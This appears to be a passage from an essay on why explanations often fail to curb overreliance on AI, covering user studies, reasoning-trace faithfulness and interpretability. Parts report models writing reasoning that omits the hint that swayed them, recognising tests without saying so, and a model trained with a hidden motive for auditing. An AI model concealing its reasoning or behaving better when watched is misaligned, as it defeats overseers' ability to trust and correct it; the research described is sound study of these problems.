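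If people don't read explanations carefully, a designer can try to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call this cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

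When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with ordinary explanations and 27% with cognitive forcing, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time. Across all the questions, cognitive forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%), so people must have lost most of that gain because they also relied less on the AI when it was right. Cognitive forcing also seemed to help some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only those who said they enjoyed hard thinking did significantly better with it when the AI was wrong.

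### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people, usually without realizing it, weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. In their view, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because studying them can take as much work as doing the task, which leaves people with no new reason to check.

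As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a user loses 30 minutes by acting on a chatbot's wrong answer, and could find the right answer alone in 10 minutes. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts every answer loses an average of 6 minutes per answer, which is less than the 10 minutes needed to work alone. A user who checks each explanation spends time on every check, plus 10 minutes whenever a check exposes a mistake.

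| Chatbot's accuracy | Time to check | Mistakes the check exposes | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 minutes | All | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 2 minutes | All | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 2 minutes | Half | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | All | 1.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

More generally, let $a$ be the chatbot's accuracy, $d$ the share of its mistakes that a check exposes, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $w$ the time it takes to work the answer out alone. Checking saves time on average only if it takes less than

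$$(1-a)\,d\,(L-w).$$

An explanation can make checking worthwhile by making it quicker or by exposing more mistakes. Checking is less worthwhile when the chatbot is more accurate, so even a sensible user may accept a larger share of its errors. Higher stakes make checking worthwhile again. If a mistake lost the user five hours, accepting the 95% accurate chatbot's answers unchecked would lose them an average of 15 minutes per answer, compared with 2.5 minutes for checking.

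Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong.

The highlighted route did not detectably change overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were slow to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the researchers made the error obvious by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when each solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

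Explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong route broke a rule, and anyone can see a line cross a wall. A chatbot's argument for a false claim may have no visible flaw. Chatbot users also have to guess how accurate the system is and how many of its mistakes they would notice, and a polished explanation may make them overestimate both.

Two other experiments suggest that written explanations carry a particular risk of overreliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people used an AI's advice to make decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning increased their overreliance, while highlighting had no notable effect. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when it came with a text explanation, more often than with any other format. Even people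 with AI experience switched to wrong suggestions 59.0% of the time when they saw bar charts.

### Explanations and links in an LLM's answers

LLM chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person ended up agreeing with it. The researchers then gave 308 people an eight-question task with Theta, an invented LLM that was wrong half the time. Chen and colleagues later used the same task in their video experiment.

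The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so that participants would need help. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were generally accurate.

| Share of people who were right | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Explanation and sources |
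|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Each question had only two answers, so everyone who was wrong when Theta was wrong gave the same answer as Theta. By that measure, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%, while adding sources lowered it to 68.2%. These rates are high partly because people tend to get these questions wrong anyway, but the explanations clearly didn't protect people from Theta's errors.

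This may be because participants thought Theta justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a fluent paragraph either way. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65.3% with no explanation or sources to 27.6%.

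Kim and colleagues point out that people who have little time or know little about a subject judge explanations by surface features such as fluency. Developers tune LLMs partly on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. As a result, LLMs are good at producing the features people use as signs of quality, whether or not the content is true.

Many users also mistake a chatbot's justification of an answer for a description of how it produced that answer. Nine of the 16 people who used ChatGPT thought its responses explained at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answer. Several participants who knew more about LLMs strongly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT's explanations describe how a normal person would reach the answer.

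People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. The researchers hadn't controlled which questions had contradictions, so those three may have been easier for other reasons. Chen and colleagues later varied contradictions deliberately and found that people who had watched the video about next-word prediction reacted to them most strongly.

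The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. Those who clicked spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08) and were paid the same whatever they answered, so under the cost-benefit account they had little reason to check.

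Links can mislead people who don't open them. Some of Theta's users said the presence of sources made its answers more credible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they barely support an answer. This is a practical problem because AI search engines often attach links that don't support their answers. The benefit that Kim and colleagues found depended on good sources.

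Making the evidence easier to inspect may not be enough to change behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an LLM's answer to a scholarly question into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the LLM less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the LLM didn't change significantly. One possible reason is that some of them made few edits because they were short of time.

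People did best with sources and no explanation when Theta was wrong, but when it was right they got only 73.4% of the questions right, compared with 79.9% when they also had an explanation. With a system that is right half the time, sources alone are slightly better overall. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, adding an explanation would be better once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would get 74% right with both and 69% with sources alone, but 90% if they accepted every answer. These figures are rough, because people would probably learn to reject fewer of a better chatbot's answers.

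### Whether a reasoning trace shows how a model decided

Many LLMs write a reasoning trace before they answer. The model generates the trace through the same kind of calculation that produces the answer, and the text doesn't display that calculation. So although the trace looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, it may not be a more honest explanation than a justification written afterwards. The trace can still affect the answer, because the model uses it as input. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

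One way to test this is to change something in the question and see whether the trace mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported these biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

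Those models wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied a similar test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which their developers had trained to reason at length. The procedure went as follows:

1. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the model's answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option.
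3. They picked out the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint.
4. They checked whether the trace acknowledged using the hint.

If a model answers C without a hint and B with it, the hint probably changed its answer. A reasoning trace that justifies B without mentioning the hint is unfaithful, because it leaves out part of the cause. On average, Claude's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer, so users can't take length as a sign that a trace is faithful.

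The test shows that a trace can omit something important, but not that the rest of it is irrelevant. A model can adopt a suggested answer without reasoning, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complicated hints that a model had to work through in its trace. These traces nearly always showed that the model had used the hints.

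Researchers can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that in smaller models derived from R1, small changes to internal activity during the reasoning could flip the final answer, which is evidence that the answers depended on the reasoning. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, since an answer can depend both on the trace and on things the trace leaves out.

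OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of reasoning traces instead of the traces themselves, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. These summaries are even further removed from the computation than the traces. In an earlier position paper, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argued that a trace may be readable only by accident, and that users shouldn't treat its readability as a reason to trust the answer.

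Even a perfectly faithful trace of a chatbot's reasoning might not help a user, because it could record a mistake that the user doesn't know enough to recognise. An argument that played no part in producing an answer can still help someone verify it, as a mathematical proof does regardless of how its author first guessed the theorem. For reducing overreliance, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

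### What people do with reasoning traces

People miss many of the flaws in an AI's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral question that involved a picture, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. In some cases, the researchers had added a contradiction or an invented detail, or removed a step. People reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the cases where the reasoning was sound.

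Missing steps were also the most common error in the unedited traces that AI models produced. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but didn't measurably change their agreement with the AI or their trust in it. Ordinary users may notice even fewer errors, because nobody asks them to look for mistakes. The experiment didn't include a group without traces, so it can't show whether traces increased or reduced reliance.

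Palod and colleagues did make that comparison. They gave people difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from R1. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow some of the reasoning but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

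| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument in its favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The trace seems to have reduced underreliance without changing overreliance. People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without it, so the figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people to accept wrong answers as well as correct ones. Only the two-sided explanation looked clearly better on both measures, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

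Bansal and colleagues had earlier tried a similar approach. When the AI was unsure, they showed people arguments for its two leading answers. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Like Steyvers's participants, some may have doubted an answer without knowing enough to find a better one. In Palod's experiment, by contrast, people only had to judge whether the answer was right.

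People's sense of having understood the AI was a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the full trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 56.5% of the time, the lowest figure for any kind of explanation. The highest, 83.0%, was for the one-sided argument, which a different model had written after R1 had answered. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that people rated R1's raw traces as less interpretable than summaries or explanations of them. When people in Palod's experiment found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful.

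A larger experiment tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning can mislead people who know something the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict whether an employer would hire job candidates. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this rating, which mattered more to the outcome than either of the others. Participants recorded an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

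When people had a personality rating that the AI lacked, those who saw only its recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who also saw a short version of its reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long version. The text was an edited version of the reasoning from Google's Gemini, similar to what commercial chatbots display. Accuracy rose in every group with the rating, but by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning and 15.0 with the long version. Seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same information, which may explain part of that gap.

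These participants had two of the safeguards that other researchers recommend. They had to think before seeing the AI's advice, and they knew exactly what information the AI was missing. They overrode the advice more often once they had the personality rating, but reading an argument that couldn't have reflected that rating still made them more likely to agree with the AI.

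## Interpretability for developers and calibration for users

A model writes its own justifications and reasoning traces, so they can leave out what determined its answer. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal activity instead. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why this matters more as models improve. His team at Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

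Researchers developed methods for looking inside a model to help the people who build and test it. Those people have different questions from a user who wants to know whether to believe an answer.

### From internal activity to a finding

As an LLM processes text, it represents each piece as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers usually get from these numbers to a finding in the following way:

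1. They run the model on many texts and record its activations.
2. They look for a pattern that tracks a concept. One tool is a probe, which estimates the probability that, say, the user is a child. Its formula is $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ is a list of weights learned from examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into "features" without needing anyone to choose the concepts first.
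3. They test the pattern by intervening. For example, they replace $x$ with $x + Nv$, where $v$ is the direction that stands for the concept and $N$ is how hard they push, and check whether the model's output changes as expected.
4. More recently, they have also trained models to translate activations into ordinary text.

The intervention is necessary because a probe can find a pattern that the model doesn't use. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causes. For example, a mention of homework might let a probe predict that the user is a child, even if the user's age has no effect on the reply.

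Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small, successful intervention, which the company calls preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 out of 129 two-option questions correctly. When researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the errors to a feature associated with refusing requests, which made the model give less weight to the correct option. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%, so it was a cause of the errors.

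Translation into text is harder to train, because nobody has a correct translation of an activation to learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this with a round trip. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding more accurate. The researchers score the result as

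$$1-\frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is true. In principle, the two copies could have developed a private code that only looked like English. The researchers found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But the descriptions contained many false claims. One, for a couplet about a rabbit, quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them with other methods.

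### A fault in the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to people who had written only in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into text descriptions. In one conversation, they found references to Russian well before the model switched to it. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In each of five conversations, all with switches to different languages, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

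The descriptions suggested that the model was treating these users as native speakers of the other language, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If prompts had been translated into English but their responses left in the original language, training on them would have taught the model to respond to faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. A developer who knows this can fix the examples, retrain the model and see whether the switching stops.

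None of this would help a user much. Someone who gets a Russian reply to an English question can already see that something has gone wrong, and learning about the faulty examples wouldn't help them judge the next answer.

### How far the methods have come

No current method explains an LLM as completely as ELIZA's script explains ELIZA. Anthropic's team spent years trying to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that this has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that do this. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

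Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards directly solving practical problems.

The tools also change quickly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved version of the J-lens, a method the company had introduced earlier that year for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. A researcher can switch to the better version, but if a company had built a user display on the old one, the same model activity might produce a different reading after the upgrade.

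### Fixing a model and judging an answer

| | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the result | Researchers and auditors | Anyone with a question |
| Decision it informs | Whether to fix, release or hold back a model | Whether to accept, check or reject this answer |
| Expertise and time | Specialist training, and time to confirm a finding by other methods | Often no training, and a minute or two |
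| What counts as success | Finding the cause of a behaviour and changing it | Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones |

An unreliable tool can be useful to developers because they can treat its output as a hypothesis. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations contained false details, but they led the researchers to the right part of the training data, which confirmed the hypothesis. A user who saw the same descriptions beside an answer couldn't search the training data. If they had to check the descriptions as well as the answer, they would only have more work to do.

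Developers also study how a model behaves across many conversations. They can learn that it tends to make a certain kind of mistake without knowing whether it has made that mistake in the answer a particular user is reading.

### When trust is warranted

Developers' knowledge protects users only if it makes users' trust depend more on how good the system is. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) offer a way to define this in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that people trust a system to do a particular thing, which they call a contract. Someone might trust a chatbot to state tax rules correctly, or to treat men and women alike. Evidence that it does one may not be evidence that it does the other.

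In their account, trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. They suggest measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and then measuring it again. The more people's trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Trust can fail this test even when the system is good. A company with a large budget may build both an accurate model and a polished interface. People who trust the model because of the interface will often be right to, but they would trust it just as much if it became less accurate. A chatbot's fluent prose can have the same effect. In Colombatto's experiment, people who happened to get more accurate advice weren't significantly more likely to accept it, so their reliance would have done badly on a similar test.

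Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how a system reaches its decisions and finding that its reasoning matches one's own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about its behaviour, such as a track record or a test. A patient might trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies (intrinsic) or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses (extrinsic).

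Explaining how a chatbot works is meant to build intrinsic trust, which requires users to understand the real process and know what a good one would look like. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson can't gain intrinsic trust in a system that does complex expert work, however simple its workings are. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction because they know no pharmacology is in that position. Interpretability is more likely to help them if developers use it to improve the chatbot, if independent experts use it to assess the chatbot, or if it produces a warning they can understand.

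### Making the model more reliable

If developers raise a chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 95%, a user who accepts every answer also becomes 95% accurate, without having learned anything. The user still accepts every wrong answer, but there are now 5 in every 100 instead of 20. This user is now more accurate than the discerning user in the earlier example, who reached 90% with an 80% accurate chatbot.

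This may be the most useful thing interpretability can do for users, since it helps even those who never read an explanation or notice a warning. But finding the cause of an odd behaviour doesn't necessarily make a model's factual claims more accurate. Repairing the mistranslated examples might stop the unwanted Russian without correcting any false dates. Suppressing Haiku's refusal feature made its answers more accurate, but only for users who had stated a harmful purpose, and a developer might prefer to leave those answers wrong.

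A user who accepts every answer has unwarranted trust by Jacovi and colleagues' test, even if the model is good, because their trust wouldn't fall if the model got worse. They might switch to a cheaper chatbot, or ask about something their own chatbot does badly, and accept those answers just as readily.

### Assessment by other experts

People can also rely on experts who have examined the system for them, which Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust "by proxy". The experts don't need to depend on the system themselves. Users need good reason to trust the experts, even if they don't understand the assessment.

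An assessment is only useful if its tests resemble ordinary use of the system, and interpretability can help to check whether they do. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. Claude's output never mentioned that it might be in a test, but in 16% of cases descriptions of its activations suggested that it had recognised the test. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and less than 1% in real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, an assessor who reads only its output could overestimate how safe it is in ordinary use.

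The same descriptions can help auditors look for hidden problems. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors who could read the descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the data that had implanted it. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is a large improvement, but auditors with the descriptions still usually failed, so one audit that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model had no hidden problems.

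Anthropic did this work on its own models. Outside assessors can do the same with open models, and the company has released versions of the tool for several of them. With a closed model, assessors need the developer's permission to look inside. Users also need an assessment that covers what they rely on the chatbot to do. An auditor's finding that a chatbot has no hidden motive is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot knows when voter registration closes.

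### Warnings driven by internal activity

A chatbot could display a warning when its internal activity suggests that it is guessing. In Lee and See's terms, the developer would be turning process information into performance information before it reaches the user. A fuel gauge does something similar for drivers, who can use it without knowing how it works. Even an imperfect gauge can help. Early ones swung wildly as the car moved, but drivers could still see whether there was any fuel left.

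Such a warning has to appear while the user is reading. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists the paper *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. It presents a method that uses little compute to detect invented entities as a model writes. Earlier methods handled only short factual questions or needed resource-intensive outside checks. A warning beside an invented name would give the user something specific to look up.

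Experiments that show users a chatbot's internal activity have mostly displayed features such as its personality or its assumptions about the user, rather than how reliable its answers are. They are still useful evidence about how people react to seeing inside a model.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that shows people how a chatbot represents them. The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models role-play 13,900 conversations with users of known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to predict the user's attribute from LLaMa2Chat's activations at the end of that sentence. The best probes were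 right between 94% and 98% of the time on role-played conversations not used in training.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers pushed its activations towards one category or another and compared the replies. GPT-4 could match the replies to the categories at least 93% of the time. In one case, the model had listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

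The finished dashboard, TalkTuner, showed the model's estimates of all four characteristics next to the conversation. Users could also change an estimate and get a new reply. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person used an ordinary chatbot, a version that showed the estimates, and a version that also let them change the estimates. Most were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates, so they weren't typical users.

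After six turns of conversation, the display was right about people's age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its picture of them was, and people reported trusting it more when the picture was correct. The controls also increased trust, because people could correct a wrong picture and get answers that suited them better. But when people discovered the chatbot stereotyping users, they often trusted it less. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. A man planning ten days in the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight.

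Chen, Wu and colleagues say the participants calibrated their trust, but the participants were calibrating it to the chatbot's guesses about them. A chatbot that correctly guesses someone's age can still suggest an exercise plan that injures them. The dashboard is much better evidence of whether a chatbot treats people alike than of whether its advice is good. A user would be unlikely to notice from one itinerary that the chatbot plans shorter trips for poorer people. The man found this by changing one setting and comparing the results, as researchers do when they intervene on a model. This suggests that the controls taught people more than the display did, although the study wasn't designed to separate the two.

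The study also couldn't measure overreliance, because there is no correct answer to a question about what to wear to a party.

Later experiments have tested displays of a chatbot's personality. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote the instructions for their own chatbots, some with a visualisation of the model's internal activity. The two groups trusted their chatbots equally before talking to them, but afterwards average trust was 5.60 with the visualisation and 5.13 without it ($p = 0.042$). The higher trust didn't seem to come from people feeling better able to predict the chatbot, and the visualisation doesn't seem to have changed the personalities they designed. The researchers suggest that people may have found the transparency comforting.

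If that explanation is right, the trust was unwarranted. It may also have had little effect on what people did. The interface in *PaperTrail*, which displayed evidence for an LLM's claims, lowered trust without significantly changing reliance. Its designers suggest that it may have raised trust among people who valued being able to verify answers and lowered it among those who noticed the errors, and an average could hide both effects.

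*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) has the most encouraging result. It studied how a chatbot's behaviour drifts during a conversation. Participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, on scales from −10 to +10. They then talked to it for ten minutes and rated it again. Displaying the chatbot's internal activity improved their calibration to the drift. So these displays can inform people about how a chatbot behaves, at least about its personality. Someone who notices that a chatbot has become more flattering has a reason to check its praise, but still has to check its facts separately.

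### Displays that reassure

An accurate display can also mislead people without anyone intending it to. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, call this an explainability pitfall and illustrate it with an experiment. People watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots behaved identically, but two explained themselves in words while the third displayed only numbers. The numbers were its estimates of how good each possible action was, but they had no labels, so viewers couldn't tell what they measured or which action each one belonged to.

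The numbers still made the robot seem more intelligent and trustworthy. People without a background in AI thought that anything so incomprehensible must be clever. People with a background in AI were misled too, but because they associated numbers with logical thinking. Many of them also expected to be able to act on the numbers later, even though they couldn't make sense of them yet. Jacovi and colleagues cite a similar finding by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues that even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of a model can develop unwarranted trust in it.

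Weizenbaum expected a program's magic to crumble once its inner workings were explained plainly enough to follow, but nobody had explained the unlabelled numbers these viewers saw. Most of what an LLM does internally is much closer to those numbers than to ELIZA's script.

A company that noticed the effect could also exploit it. Ehsan and Riedl distinguish pitfalls from dark patterns, which designers create to trick people, but warn that a pitfall can become a dark pattern. A panel of flickering activations might make a chatbot look open and scientific, and would cost less than making the chatbot more accurate.

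Defenders of these displays can reply that the tools are new and barely tested. When Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner, others had proposed such dashboards but hadn't tested how users would react. The robot experiment used about the least helpful display possible, and its participants watched videos instead of relying on the robot. Ehsan and Riedl want designers to keep using explanations, but they recommend designs that make people stop and think, for instance by asking what the system would have done in a slightly different case. TalkTuner's controls already let users try this.

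Better experiments could test whether a display informs users or just reassures them. Researchers could give some users a warning light that responds to the model's internal activity, and others an identical light that comes on just as often but at random. If the real light is informative, people who have it should catch more errors than people with the random one, without rejecting more right answers. Comparing the real light only with no light could be misleading, because even uninformative hedges helped people in Kim's medical experiment.
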